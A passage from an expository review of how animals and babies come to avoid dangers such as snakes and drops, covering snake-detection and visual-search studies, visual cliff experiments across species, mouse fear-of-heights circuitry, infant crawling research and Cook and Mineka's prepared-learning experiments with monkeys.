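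Van Le and colleagues believed that neither monkey had ever met a snake. This is likely but not certain, since both spent their first two years in a walled enclosure on Amami, a Japanese island with wild pit vipers. The choice of pictures is a bigger weakness. All four snakes pictured were pit vipers and the only other animals were monkeys, so the neurons might have responded just as strongly to a leopard or a lizard. The recordings also didn't measure fear, since the monkeys were doing a picture-matching task for juice.

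### Testing the scales

If primates have a snake detector, it may respond to scales, which remain visible when grass or leaves hide most of the snake's body. Isbell and Etting (2017) tested this with wild vervet monkeys by laying a strip of snakeskin in a gap of less than 3 centimetres between two towels. The monkeys became more watchful whether the skin was rounded like a body or lay flat. This identifies a cue that vervets use, but it does not show that they inherited the response, because wild vervets have plenty of chances to learn about snakes.

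In *Japanese monkeys rapidly noticed snake-scale cladded salamanders, similar to detecting snakes*, Kawai (2024) tested three monkeys that had never seen a real snake. Each monkey saw nine grey pictures at a time on a touchscreen and earned food by touching the odd one out, either a snake among eight salamanders or a salamander among eight snakes. Kawai had matched the pictures for brightness and contrast. The monkeys took about a second to respond, and their median times were 40 to 52 milliseconds shorter when the odd one out was a snake.

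Kawai then pasted snake skin onto the same salamanders, leaving their heads and legs bare, and the snakes' advantage disappeared. One monkey now had the same median time for both animals. The other two found the scaly salamanders about 40 milliseconds sooner than the snakes, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of them.

This supports the idea that scales are the cue, but the monkeys had already searched for other snake pictures in an earlier experiment, and each did at least 4,500 practice trials before Kawai collected his data. The test with scaly salamanders also always came second. Because the salamanders were targets in some trials and background in others, adding scales changed both. One monkey's median time to find a snake rose from 1,055 to 1,215 milliseconds, perhaps because a snake is harder to pick out among eight other scaly animals.

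### The objection to visual-search studies

Similar problems affect much of the evidence from people. In 2001 Arne Öhman, Anders Flykt and Francisco Esteves asked volunteers to look for a picture that differed from the others in a grid. The volunteers found a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than a flower or mushroom among snakes or spiders. Each plant picture added to the grid slowed their search for a snake or spider by only about 3 milliseconds. Many psychologists took this as evidence that threats grab attention automatically.

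Critics pointed out that the background changed along with the target. People may have been slow to find a flower among snakes because each snake held their gaze, or because flowers are easier to search through. The snakes were also animals and the flowers were plants. Jason Tipples and colleagues repeated the search in 2002 with threatening animals, and each extra picture added 11 milliseconds to the time people took to find an animal, compared with 28 for a plant. When they used harmless animals instead, each extra picture added only 8 milliseconds. If people find animals of any kind faster than plants, that would explain these results without any special response to danger.

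Some later experiments used better comparisons. *Fast Detector/First Responder*, a review, describes one in which macaques that had never met a snake found pictures of snakes faster than pictures of koalas, but found pictures of spiders no faster. Pre-school children found pictures of snakes faster than pictures of caterpillars. Kawai and He (2016), in *Breaking Snake Camouflage*, covered pictures with visual noise and found that people recognised snakes more accurately than birds, cats or fish. *Preferential attentional engagement drives attentional bias to snakes in Japanese macaques* distinguished between attracting attention and holding it, and found that snakes attract it, although the comparison pictures were again flowers.

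The advantage for snakes therefore does not depend entirely on comparing animals with plants. It is less clear whether it applies to snakes in general. Landová, Peléšková and colleagues (2020), in *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones*, complain that researchers usually treat snakes as a single category and often do not name the species. In their experiment, pictures of ten kinds of viper affected people's skin resistance, a sign of bodily arousal, more than pictures of ten harmless burrowing snakes did. Results from experiments that use only vipers may therefore not apply to other snakes.

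### What babies notice

Babies have had less time than adults to learn that snakes are dangerous. Those aged 8 to 14 months turn towards pictures of snakes faster than towards pictures of flowers but, as with other comparisons of animals with plants, the difference may not be specific to snakes. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?* also describes recordings from babies aged 7 to 10 months, in which snakes produced a larger response over the visual part of the brain than frogs or caterpillars did.

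In 2017, Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues looked for signs of arousal by measuring six-month-olds' pupils while the babies viewed pictures of snakes and fish, or spiders and flowers. Their pupils widened more for snakes than for fish, and more for spiders than for flowers. Pupils also widen when something is merely interesting, so this doesn't prove fear. None of these experiments showed babies trying to get away from a snake, and together they are much stronger evidence of early attention than of early fear.

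Adults, too, may notice snakes quickly without fearing them. *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory* reviews recordings of brain activity in people looking at pictures, and concludes that snakes capture early attention regardless of how much fear people report. Researchers disagree about whether this can happen before a person is aware of the snake.

### What a detector is worth without fear

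Noticing a snake protects a monkey only if the monkey then keeps its distance. Suppose a monkey passes 10 hidden snakes in a year and would notice 6 of them without a specialized snake detector, or 9 with one. If it avoids every snake it notices, the detector cuts its close encounters from 4 to 1. If it avoids only half, they fall from 7 to 5.5, and if it avoids none, they stay at 10 with or without the detector.

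A detector alone is therefore not a danger prior, because it does not make the animal treat the snake as dangerous. The caution has to come from something else. Neophobia might make a monkey cautious when it first meets a snake. Later, the monkey might remember a narrow escape, or it might have learned from another monkey's alarm, as rhesus monkeys did in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989). A detector could also help with this learning, since a monkey that is already looking at the snake can more easily tell what frightened its companion.

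Separating detection from fear also makes mistakes less harmful. All snakes have scales, but only about 35 per cent of the 3,709 known species use venom to kill their prey, according to Landová and colleagues, and the World Health Organization lists about 250 as medically important. A monkey that fled from every patch of scales would often abandon food unnecessarily. A second look takes almost no time and is usually safe, because a resting snake is dangerous only at close range. A mouse under a diving hawk has less than a second to act, so a detector that only drew its attention upward would help it little.

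## Fear of heights and the visual cliff across species

A drop is a simpler danger than a hawk or a snake because it does not move, and an animal can avoid it by stopping. But it is hard to study safely, since naive animals that walk over real edges get hurt. In the 1950s, the Cornell psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk solved this problem with the *visual cliff*, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The deep side looks like a sheer drop, but the glass supports the animal's weight.

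Rodkey's *A brief history of Eleanor Gibson's visual cliff research* traces the visual cliff to rats that Gibson and Walk had raised in the dark for an experiment on recognising shapes. Raising them was a lot of work, so the researchers wanted a second use for them. They expected that rats with no visual experience would judge depth badly and walk onto either side of the cliff. Textbooks usually present the visual cliff instead as an experiment on babies, and some say Gibson thought of it at the rim of the Grand Canyon.

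The first visual cliff was a sheet of glass held up by clamps, with checked wallpaper 3 inches (8 cm) below it on one side and 53 inches (135 cm) below it on the other. Each rat started on a low board across the middle, and the researchers noted which side it stepped onto and watched it for five minutes. Rats raised in the dark chose the shallow side as consistently as rats raised in the light. Gibson and Walk tested whether a draught or a smell was steering the rats by putting wallpaper directly under the glass on both sides. The rats then explored both halves freely.

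Gibson and Walk next tested newborn farm animals, and only later babies. Rodkey's *The Visual Cliff's Forgotten Menagerie* (2015) reports that pigs, dogs and monkeys were also tested on the cliff. The table combines results from Rodkey's history with those for kittens from Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* and those for turtles from Kear's *Experiments with young nidifugous birds on a visual cliff* (1967).

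| Animal | Behaviour on the visual cliff |
|---|---|
| Chicks less than a day old | Avoided the deep side completely |
| Newborn kids and lambs | Avoided the deep side completely |
| Rats raised in the light | Consistently chose the shallow side |
| Rats raised in the dark | Consistently chose the shallow side |
| Kittens raised in the light | Preferred the shallow side |
| Kittens raised in the dark | Showed no preference |
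| Aquatic turtles | At least 70 per cent chose the shallow side |
| Babies aged 6 to 14 months | 27 of 36 left the board; all 27 crawled onto the shallow side and 3 also onto the deep side |

When Gibson placed the kids and lambs on the deep side, they froze or refused to put their feet down. On a version of the table with an adjustable floor, goats froze once the floor was more than a foot (30 cm) below the glass. They never became comfortable there, although the glass had held them every time. A learned fear would normally fade after so many harmless trials.

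The results for rats are less consistent than the table suggests. Nautilus reports that rats were more willing than other animals to explore the deep side because they test for solid ground with their whiskers. In early trials without a raised board, rats seemed to pay little attention to the surface below. At least one later experiment also found poorer depth perception in rats raised in the dark until they were 90 days old. The babies' results are also incomplete, since nine of the 36 never left the board and so chose neither side.

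According to the summary printed with Gibson and Walk's best-known account, *The "Visual Cliff"* (Scientific American, 1960), every species tested by then seemed able to perceive and avoid a drop as soon as it could move about. Gibson was making the narrow argument that an animal can judge depth without first connecting the sight of it with the experience of falling. The visual cliff is good evidence for this. Many readers took the result to mean that fear of heights is inborn, but an animal may judge depth correctly without fearing it.

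### Does avoidance fit a species' way of life?

Gibson and Walk reasoned that a species can survive only if its young can judge depth by the time they move around on their own. Chicks, lambs and young goats fit this rule, because they walk within hours of hatching or birth and avoid the deep side on their first day. The rule is hard to disprove with the visual cliff, however, because an animal can't choose a side until it can move around. The only possible exception is a species whose young start moving around before they avoid drops, as human babies do.

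Kittens may also need experience before they avoid a drop. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens, which otherwise lived in the dark, on a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same motion. The kittens that had walked later avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, but those that had ridden did not. Apparently the kittens had to see the world move as a result of their own steps.

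A better test of selection is to compare related species whose young face different drops. Kear tested ten birds from each of twelve species, all less than a day old and taken straight from the incubator or the nest. The deep side was only 20 cm below the glass. Each bird made ten choices, giving 100 per species.

| Species | Nest site | Choices of the deep side |
|---|---|---|
| Partridge | On the ground | 6% |
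| Australian white-eye (a diving duck) | On the ground | 13% |
| Pheasant | On the ground | 14% |
| Mallard | 8 to 10 per cent of nests off the ground | 23% |
| Muscovy duck | In holes at ground level or above | 36% |
| Mandarin duck | In holes above the ground | 46% |
| Comb duck | In holes above the ground | 49% |
| Wood duck | In holes above the ground | 54% |

The other four species, which nest mainly on the ground or in a mixture of places, chose the deep side 19 to 22 per cent of the time. A wood duckling hatches in a tree hole and must soon jump to the ground to join its mother, so a firm refusal to go over an edge would kill it. The ducklings from tree holes could evidently see the difference in depth, because they ran off the board on the shallow side but leapt from it on the deep side. They did not prefer the drop either, as Kear points out, and a duckling that did might jump off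 every cliff it came to.

Ten choices by one bird are not independent evidence, but the first choices alone show the same pattern. In the three species at the top of the table, 27 of 30 birds went to the shallow side first, compared with 15 of 30 in the three at the bottom. Relatedness between species is a bigger problem. Mandarin and wood ducks belong to the same genus, so they may have inherited their readiness to jump from one ancestor. If so, fewer independent cases support the pattern than the table has rows.

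Living in water explains much less. Gibson and Walk suggested that turtles might do poorly because aquatic animals have less reason to fear a fall, or because turtles see depth badly. Yet the white-eye, which feeds on and under the water, avoided the deep side almost as reliably as the partridge. Nyström and Hansson (1974), in *Interaction Between Early Experience and Depth Avoidance in Young Eider Ducks*, found that wild eider broods entered the sea for the first time without slowing at the shoreline. Ten young eiders raised in the dark nevertheless resisted strongly when the researchers pushed them towards the deep side of a visual cliff, so the birds may not treat water as a drop.

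Gulls allow a similar comparison. McLannahan (1973), in *Some Aspects of the Ontogeny of Cliff Nesting Behaviour in the Kittiwake*, studied how chicks develop in the kittiwake, a small gull that nests on sheer cliffs, and in the herring gull, which often nests on flatter ground. Kittiwake ledges may be only 8 to 10 cm wide. According to *Kittiwake chicks* (2023), the parents build a nest with a deep cup, and the chicks generally face the cliff. A chick in this position hardly needs to judge depth, so a cliff-nesting bird can be safe without being especially afraid of heights. The chicks of other cliff-nesters, such as the thick-billed murre, have to leave the ledge before they can fly. Selection depends on what the young bird must do next, which the height of its nest predicts only roughly.

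### Mice on a high platform

An animal's choice of side on the visual cliff shows that it avoids a drop, but not whether it is afraid. Shang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for other signs of fear in *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*. They put adult mice, mostly males, on an open platform 20 cm square and 30 cm high for the first time. The mice explored the centre for up to nine seconds, then crept to the edge with their hind feet well back, stretched their heads out and retreated. After several such visits they stopped and trembled for 1 to 17 seconds before starting again.

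Unlike mice freezing under a looming disc, the trembling mice kept moving their heads and necks while their legs stayed still. Their hearts also beat faster. On platforms of the same size and height with walls, even transparent ones, the mice moved and groomed themselves more and did not tremble. Shang and colleagues infer that a mouse has to put its head over the edge to detect the danger.

Mice began trembling when the platform was about 10 cm high, and their overall fear response increased with height before levelling off above 20 cm. Most mice jumped or climbed down within half an hour from platforms lower than 5 cm, but very few managed it from more than 10 cm. Since a mouse can survive falls from far higher than 20 cm, the threshold may reflect whether it can get down under control rather than whether it would survive a fall.

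In the dark, behaviour no longer changed with height. The mice were still uneasy and none left even a 5 cm platform, but they poked their heads over the edge more often and trembled less. A transparent floor made them tremble longer, and sight in one eye was enough to produce the fear. These findings agree with the visual cliff results in *A novel immunodeficient NOD.SCID-rd1 mouse model of retinitis pigmentosa*, where mice with degenerated retinas stepped onto either side equally often, while sighted mice preferred the shallow side.

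Many explanations of dizziness at heights involve a conflict between the eyes and the balance organs of the inner ear. Shang and colleagues tested this by damaging the balance organs with drugs. Some treated mice balanced so poorly that they quickly sank in a swimming test, yet they feared the platform as much as before. Mice that lost function in both ears trembled more than untreated mice. Shaving off the whiskers made no clear difference.

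The researchers then traced the signal through the brain. It passed from the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a small region that receives information about light from the eye, to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that also triggers escape from looming discs. Mice without a primary visual cortex, which builds detailed images, were just as afraid, so the signal did not need that region. When the researchers silenced the geniculate cells, the mice explored the edge more and trembled less. Blocking only the connection between the two regions also reduced the fear of heights but left learned fear intact. Silencing the periaqueductal grey itself had the strongest effect. Most of those mice kept going at the edge until they fell or were hanging from it, and a few jumped.

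How the geniculate cells excite the periaqueductal grey is less certain, because most of the cells that respond to height are inhibitory. Shang and colleagues think these cells may silence other inhibitory cells, which would release the neurons that drive the defence from inhibition.

The superior colliculus starts the escape from a looming disc but suppresses fear of heights. Silencing it made mice more afraid on the platform, as did silencing part of the amygdala. A mouse on a ledge has to step carefully, and bolting could kill it, which may be why its brain handles the two dangers differently. Some of these findings come from very few animals, and one experiment used three mice per group.

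A single 30-minute visit to the platform strengthened the fear, though the mice were not harmed. When they returned two days later, they trembled sooner and for longer, even if the platform was a different colour and stood in different surroundings. The effect was still present after 30 days. Boredom with a familiar place could explain reduced exploration, but not trembling. The mice had not fallen, so a fall cannot have strengthened their fear, but half an hour without a way down may have been unpleasant enough to do so.

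Shang and colleagues call the first response innate because laboratory mice have no history of bad falls. But the mice were adults that had probably climbed around their cages and dropped short distances many times, so their fear may still depend on ordinary experience of movement.

### Crawling and wariness in babies

Mothers commonly report that newly crawling babies will plunge off a bed or a staircase if nobody stops them. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) note that babies begin to avoid drops within two to four weeks of starting to crawl. Experience seems to matter more than age. In 1984 Bennett Bertenthal, Joseph Campos and Karen Barrett tested babies aged 7½ to 8½ months on the visual cliff. Of those who had been crawling for about 11 days, 35 per cent avoided the deep side, compared with 65 per cent of those who had been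 crawling for about 41 days.

Babies can see depth before they can crawl. When researchers lower pre-crawling six-month-olds towards the glass, the babies stretch out their hands for the shallow side but not for the deep one, yet they land happily on the deep side. Walk (1969), in *Two types of depth discrimination by the human infant*, used another method to separate seeing a drop from minding it. He let babies crawl to their mothers over either side, then had the mothers call them across the deep side. The percentages below leave out babies who would not move.

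| Depth below the glass | Chose the shallow side when free to choose | Crossed the deep side when called, under 10 months | Crossed the deep side when called, 10 months or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 cm | 73% | 92% | 77% |
| 25 cm | 93% | 65% | 21% |
| 51 cm | 100% | 32% | 22% |
| 102 cm | 95% | 8% | 7% |

Nearly all the babies could tell a 25 cm drop from solid ground, yet most of the younger ones would cross it to reach their mothers. The older babies were much less willing to cross at that depth, and this was the only clear difference between the ages. Walk attributed it to the older babies' sharper sense of visual motion.

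Falls do not explain the change either. According to Anderson and colleagues, babies who have fallen more are not reliably more cautious. They favour an explanation that Bertenthal and Campos first proposed, which begins with *visual proprioception*, the sense of one's own movement that comes from sight. It makes a passenger in a stationary train feel that the train is moving when the one alongside pulls out. When a baby crawls forward, the floor and walls stream past at the sides of its view. A carried baby sees no such regular pattern, because it may be facing in any direction.

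On this account, babies learn with crawling practice to use the streaming of the scene at the sides of their vision to keep their balance. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surface is suddenly far away, and the streaming almost stops. The baby's body still senses movement but its eyes detect very little, so the baby feels unsteady, and that feeling makes the drop unpleasant.

Audun Dahl and colleagues tested this in two 2013 studies, which Anderson and colleagues describe. Both used a "moving room", a small enclosure whose side walls slide while the baby sits still. Sensors under the seat recorded how closely the baby's swaying followed the walls. Among babies who had just begun to crawl, those who swayed more with the walls were more likely to refuse the deep side of the visual cliff. Swaying did not predict whether they would cross the shallow side.

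This was only a correlation, so in the second study the researchers randomly assigned some babies who could not yet crawl to 15 days of practice driving a small motorised cart by pulling a joystick. The other babies had no such practice. The researchers then lowered each baby onto both sides of the cliff. The drivers' heart rates rose more on the deep side, relative to the shallow side, than those of the other babies. The drivers also swayed more in the moving room, and this statistically accounted for their stronger heart response. Driving the cart therefore had roughly the same effect on the babies as walking had on the kittens in the carousel.

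The type of crawling also seems to matter. In *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2019) measured how closely the swaying of 49 babies aged 8 to 9 months followed moving side walls. Hands-and-knees crawlers averaged 0.55, belly crawlers 0.41 and non-crawlers 0.39. When the whole room moved, all three groups scored about the same. A belly crawler can hardly topple over, so it has little need to use its peripheral vision for balance. If the account is right, belly crawlers should also be slow to become wary of drops, but this experiment did not include a visual cliff.

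Changing what babies see at the edge is a more direct test. In an experiment still under way in 2013, Anderson and colleagues built a corridor over the deep side of the cliff, with either plain or heavily patterned walls. The patterns gave babies more visual streaming without making the glass look more solid. Early results showed that babies with more than six weeks of crawling experience were more likely to cross when the walls were patterned than when they were plain.

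The extra trembling in mice with damage to both ears complicates this explanation. If fear of heights came from a mismatch between the eyes and the inner ear, destroying the balance organs should have reduced it. The trembling would fit the idea that animals feel unstable, because a mouse with damaged balance organs presumably depends more on its eyes to stay upright, so losing visual information at an edge might trouble it more. The results therefore count more against a simple conflict between the senses than against a feeling of instability.

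### Judging what the body can do

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, argues that babies avoid drops because they learn what their bodies can manage, not because they are afraid. Psychologists call the actions that a place makes possible for a particular body *affordances*. For example, one baby can crawl down a 10 cm step that another cannot. *Infant Drowning Prevention* applies the same reasoning to babies at the water's edge.

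If babies have a general fear of heights, they should avoid drops equally well whether sitting or crawling. Adolph (2000) tested this in *Specificity of Learning* by placing 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and varying its width from 0 to 90 cm. No glass covered the gap, and an experimenter caught babies who fell. The babies had been sitting for an average of 104 days and crawling for 45. In both postures, they had to lean over the gap to reach a toy.

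The babies judged the gap well when sitting. The widest gap they could reach across averaged 27 cm, and they fell on only 19 per cent of trials with gaps beyond their own limit, mostly because they did not try to reach across. When crawling, they could manage only about 10 cm, and they fell on 61 per cent of trials with gaps beyond their limit. Six of the 19 babies tried to crawl across every gap, including the 90 cm one, which was effectively a sheer drop.

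The babies did not seem to learn from falling during the session. When the experimenter repeated a gap after a baby's first fall at that width, the baby tried again 88 per cent of the time. Trust that the experimenter would catch them cannot explain why they were less careful than when sitting, because the same experimenter stood ready then too. But it may explain why falls had so little effect, since a gentle catch is less unpleasant than hitting the floor.

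Infants who have learned to avoid drops while crawling misjudge them again when they start to walk. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes an experiment by Kari Kretch and Adolph with a real drop adjustable from 0 to 90 cm. Twelve-month-olds who had crawled for months and 18-month-olds who had walked for months accurately judged which drops they could manage. Twelve-month-olds who had just begun to walk stepped off the 90 cm drop on half of the trials, although it was taller than they were.

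Babies may know something about the danger of a fall and still walk over an edge. By about this age, they are sensitive to danger in others' actions. *Dangerous Ground* tested this by showing babies a ball that broke more badly when it fell into deeper trenches, then animations of characters near trenches of different depths.

Adolph, Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argued in 2014 that researchers had mistaken avoidance for fear. Babies at an edge often explore it and look for other ways down instead of drawing back. In Kretch and Adolph's experiment, the experienced 18-month-old walkers tried methods such as sitting or backing down on 41 per cent of trials at 90 cm, which was not especially safe but does not suggest terror.

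A faster heartbeat on the deep side shows that the baby reacts differently to the two sides, but it could come from fear, effort or general arousal. *How we know what babies know* also cautions that a physiological response may reflect different psychological processes in babies than in adults. Dahl's babies could not crawl away, so the experiment did not show whether the same reaction would have stopped them at an edge.

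Walk's figures also fit the idea that babies judge their own abilities. Twelve-month-old crawlers can safely manage drops between 6 and 23 cm, depending on the child. Walk's older babies usually crossed a depth of 13 cm but refused 25 cm, which is just beyond that range. Similarly, the mice on the platform began to tremble at about the height from which they could no longer get down.

### Mothers' faces at the edge

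Babies can also use another person's expression to decide whether to cross. In one experiment, mothers stood on the far side of a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 cm and posed either a happy or a fearful expression. Among the twelve-month-olds, 74 per cent of those whose mothers looked happy crossed, but none of those whose mothers looked afraid did.

Karasik and colleagues identify several problems with this result. About 40 per cent of the babies in each condition did not complete the experiment, and many of the others never looked at their mothers before crossing. In the fearful condition, 11 of 17 babies moved onto the deep side before turning back, so they would have fallen from a real cliff. The 30 cm drop was also too large for most crawlers of that age to manage, although the original researchers had assumed it was borderline.

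Their own experiment used the adjustable drop and let mothers use speech and gestures as well as facial expressions. It included 11 experienced crawlers and 10 new walkers, all aged 12 months, and 9 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The experienced babies followed their mothers' advice mainly when the drop was close to the limit of what they could manage. The new walkers followed advice only at the highest drops, and inconsistently even there, and they still fell. A mother's warning therefore helps least when her child has just started walking and most needs it. Such warnings are also unlikely to cause babies' first wariness of heights, because Anderson and colleagues report that babies begin to use these signals well after they start to avoid heights.

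### What would settle the disagreement

The two accounts differ most sharply about the first weeks of walking. A baby that has crawled for months already uses its side vision for balance, so if losing that information causes wariness, the baby should be wary of edges as soon as it starts walking. If it has to relearn what its body can do upright, it should walk straight over them. New walkers stepped off the 90 cm drop on half of trials, which favours Adolph's relearning account. But Karasik and colleagues also cite an experiment in which new walkers were no more willing than experienced crawlers to cross a visual cliff.

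No difference between the two devices obviously explains this conflict. The glass should make babies bolder, since they can feel that it is solid. A useful experiment would test the same new walkers on a visual cliff and a real drop of equal depth, recording their heart rates and facial expressions along with their choices. If babies are wary on the trials where they stop but calm on those where they step off, wariness probably helps hold them back. If they stop just as often without showing wariness, they are judging the drop without fear.

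Researchers could also test these accounts by training babies to drive the motorised cart, then putting them at a real drop within days of their starting to crawl. On Campos's account, these babies should hold back sooner than other new crawlers because they already rely on visual streaming. Adolph would expect no advantage, because driving while seated teaches a baby nothing about balancing on its hands and knees.

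Both explanations could also be partly right. Visual instability might make an edge unpleasant, while the child learns through practice in each posture which edges it can handle. That would explain why babies lowered onto the deep side react to it before they can judge a drop accurately.

### What animals inherit

Chicks, young goats and lambs inherit a nearly ready-made response to drops. With at most a few hours of visual experience and no history of falls, they avoid the deep side, and the goats and lambs also freeze on it. Differences between duckling species are better evidence of selection, because the newly hatched birds had equally little experience and each species' behaviour matched the jump it has to make. Mice have an unlearned fear of visible depth and a dedicated circuit for it, although nobody has ruled out that everyday climbing contributes.

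Babies inherit less of their caution about heights. They can see depth before they crawl, but they become cautious only after weeks of moving themselves around. How long they have been crawling matters much more than the age at which they started. Humans seem to have evolved good depth vision and a way of developing caution through ordinary movement. Mallard ducklings' response to an adult's call depends on ordinary experience in much the same way.

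A fear of heights that develops through crawling still counts as a danger prior, because the baby learns it from moving around rather than from being hurt. Almost every healthy baby eventually moves about on its own, so natural selection can rely on that experience as safely as on a gene. Learning the fear this way may even be an advantage, because a child's reach, strength and balance change every month, and an inborn limit that suited a new crawler would be wrong for a toddler.

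The drawback is that it takes time. Gibson once had to set a newborn goat down quickly while its twin was being born, so she stood it on a tall camera stand, where it waited calmly until she could fetch it. A human baby that has just learned to crawl would need someone to hold it there.

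## Prepared learning: fears that are acquired more easily than others

Babies become wary of drops by crawling, without having to fall. Rhesus monkeys also seem to need some experience before they strongly fear snakes. The wild-reared monkeys probably did not learn their fear from bites, because India, where they came from, has many deadly snakes. Öhman and Mineka argue that they learned it by watching other monkeys react fearfully to snakes. Psychologists call learning a fear this way *observational conditioning*. It lets an animal learn about a danger that has harmed or nearly harmed others.

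However, a monkey that learned from every fright it saw would pick up many useless fears. For example, another monkey might be looking at a flower when it hears a leopard, and the observer could learn to fear flowers. Observational conditioning would be more useful if monkeys learned to fear some things more readily than others. *Prepared learning* is learning some associations faster than others, or keeping them longer, because of the species' evolutionary history.

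### Seligman's theory

The American psychologist Martin Seligman proposed the idea of prepared learning in 1970 and applied it to human phobias in 1971. Rats associate illness with a taste but not with a light. This does not fit the assumption of most earlier theorists, who followed Ivan Pavlov and Edward Thorndike in thinking that an animal could link any cue with any outcome about equally well, as long as the cues were equally noticeable.

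People often develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights but rarely of hammers, knives or electrical outlets, although they may be just as likely to have a bad experience with those. In studies of 206 cases in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland, raters judged how dangerous each patient's feared object or situation would have been before modern technology. Most phobias scored 4 or 5 out of 5. But these scores depend on guesses about prehistoric life, and they do not show how the patients became afraid.

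Seligman's theory makes several predictions, and some could be true even if others are false. An animal should acquire a prepared fear quickly, often after one bad event, and the fear should extinguish slowly. The learning should also be selective, so that a snake is an especially good cue for harm but not for food. In 1972 Seligman and Hager added that prepared learning should depend less on reasoning than other learning does. This would help explain why people with phobias stay afraid even though they usually know that their fear is excessive.

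Bayes' rule shows how a prior could produce fast learning. Suppose that a companion's fright is five times as likely near a dangerous object as near a safe one, and that a monkey starts out giving snake-like things a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and flowers a 1 per cent chance. After one fright, its estimate rises to about 56 per cent for the snake but only about 5 per cent for the flower. The same prior would slow extinction, because the monkey would need more safe encounters to bring the higher estimate down.

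An animal born afraid of snakes would not need to learn that fear. Öhman and Mineka think that inborn responses suit dangers that never change, such as suffocation. Predators vary between places and over time, and some hunt only one kind of prey. An animal that avoided all predators would lose good feeding grounds for no benefit. An animal that learns quickly can fear only the predators that threaten it where it lives.

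### The fear module

Öhman and Mineka built on Seligman's theory by proposing that mammals have a *fear module*, a partly independent brain system that evolved to deal with threats to life. It has four characteristics.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | Dangers that recurred during evolution activate the module more easily than other things do |
| Automaticity | A threat can activate it before the person is aware of the threat |
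| Encapsulation | Once it is active, conscious thought can do little to stop it |
| Dedicated circuit | It relies on evolutionarily old parts of the brain, especially the amygdala |

None of these four characteristics proves that the module evolved to handle danger. For example, long practice can also make a response automatic. Öhman and Mineka compare the characteristics to the signs of an illness, which make a diagnosis more convincing when they occur together.

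Much of the evidence that these responses are automatic comes from pictures that people cannot consciously identify. In these experiments, a picture appears for 30 milliseconds before a scrambled picture replaces it, and people can only guess what they saw. Öhman and Joaquim Soares found in 1994 that people afraid of snakes still sweated more after hidden snakes than after hidden spiders, flowers or mushrooms. In other experiments, people first received shocks along with clearly visible pictures. When the pictures were later hidden, people still responded to the snake or spider that had come with shocks, but not to the flower or mushroom. However, Anders Flykt reported in 1999 that hidden pictures of guns pointing at the viewer had a similar effect, so automatic responses are not limited to ancient dangers.

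The evidence for a dedicated circuit comes largely from animals that learned to fear tones and other neutral cues, as Öhman and Mineka acknowledge. These experiments show that the amygdala is central to learned fear, but not that prepared fears have a circuit of their own.

### Monkeys that learned from videotapes

Cook and Mineka tested whether some fears are acquired more easily than others in 22 laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. To get a treat, each monkey had to reach over an open, transparent box with an object inside. Before training, the monkeys reached over toy snakes and artificial flowers as readily as over wooden blocks.

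The researchers filmed two other monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the snake out and replaced it with either a smaller toy snake or brightly coloured silk flowers. Half of the tapes therefore showed a monkey that seemed terrified of flowers. Its behaviour was identical to that on the snake tapes, which mattered because monkeys become more afraid when they watch a more intense fright. All the tapes also showed the filmed monkeys calmly reaching over wooden blocks.

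Each observer watched one kind of tape in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Afterwards, monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer before reaching over a toy snake than over a block. They also showed more signs of distress, such as retreating to the back of the cage, grimacing or clutching the bars. Monkeys that had watched the flower tapes still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

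Cook and Mineka then tested 20 more monkeys with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time each monkey saw both toys on the tapes, one with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one.

| What frightened the filmed monkey | What it was calm with | What the observers feared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Toy snakes | Blocks | Toy snakes |
| Flowers | Blocks | Nothing tested |
| Toy crocodile | Toy rabbit and blocks | Toy crocodile |
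| Toy rabbit | Toy crocodile and blocks | Nothing tested |

The last row helps rule out *sensitisation*, in which general alarm brings out a weak fear that an animal already has. If the tapes had only done this, the monkeys that saw a companion terrified of a rabbit should have become afraid of the crocodile on the same tapes, but they did not. In a similar earlier experiment with snakes and flowers, 2 of the 13 monkeys that watched a companion fear flowers showed signs of fearing snakes, but the group as a whole did not.

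Each monkey in the flower group watched 144 minutes of fear directed at flowers, in sessions of two tapes with six one-minute frights each. In experiments with a live frightened monkey and a snake, observers had learned as much as they were going to after about eight minutes. A Bayesian learner that treated every fright as new evidence would have become sure that flowers were dangerous, even from a very low prior probability. Perhaps the monkeys discounted the repeats because they kept seeing the same two tapes, or perhaps their way of learning from others hardly connects flowers with fear at all.

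### Flowers as a cue for food

The flower group might have failed to learn because flowers are hard to notice or remember, which would have nothing to do with danger. Researchers have to test the same cues with a different outcome to show a *selective association*, in which an animal readily links a cue to one kind of outcome but not to another.

In another experiment, published in 1990, Cook and Mineka again showed monkeys toy snakes and flowers on videotape, but the pictures now signaled whether the monkeys could earn food. The monkeys learned to use the flowers about as readily as the snakes. Monkeys therefore failed to learn to fear flowers even though they could see them, tell them from other things and learn what they predicted.

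This also rules out the idea that snakes are better cues for everything. The control used only snakes and flowers, so it is less certain that the rabbit would also have been a good cue for food.

### Why the monkey experiments are stronger than human ones

People who take part in experiments have already seen snakes in films and heard warnings about them. If they learn to fear snakes quickly, this experience could be the reason. The monkeys had no such history, and before watching the tapes they were no more afraid of the toy snakes than of the blocks.

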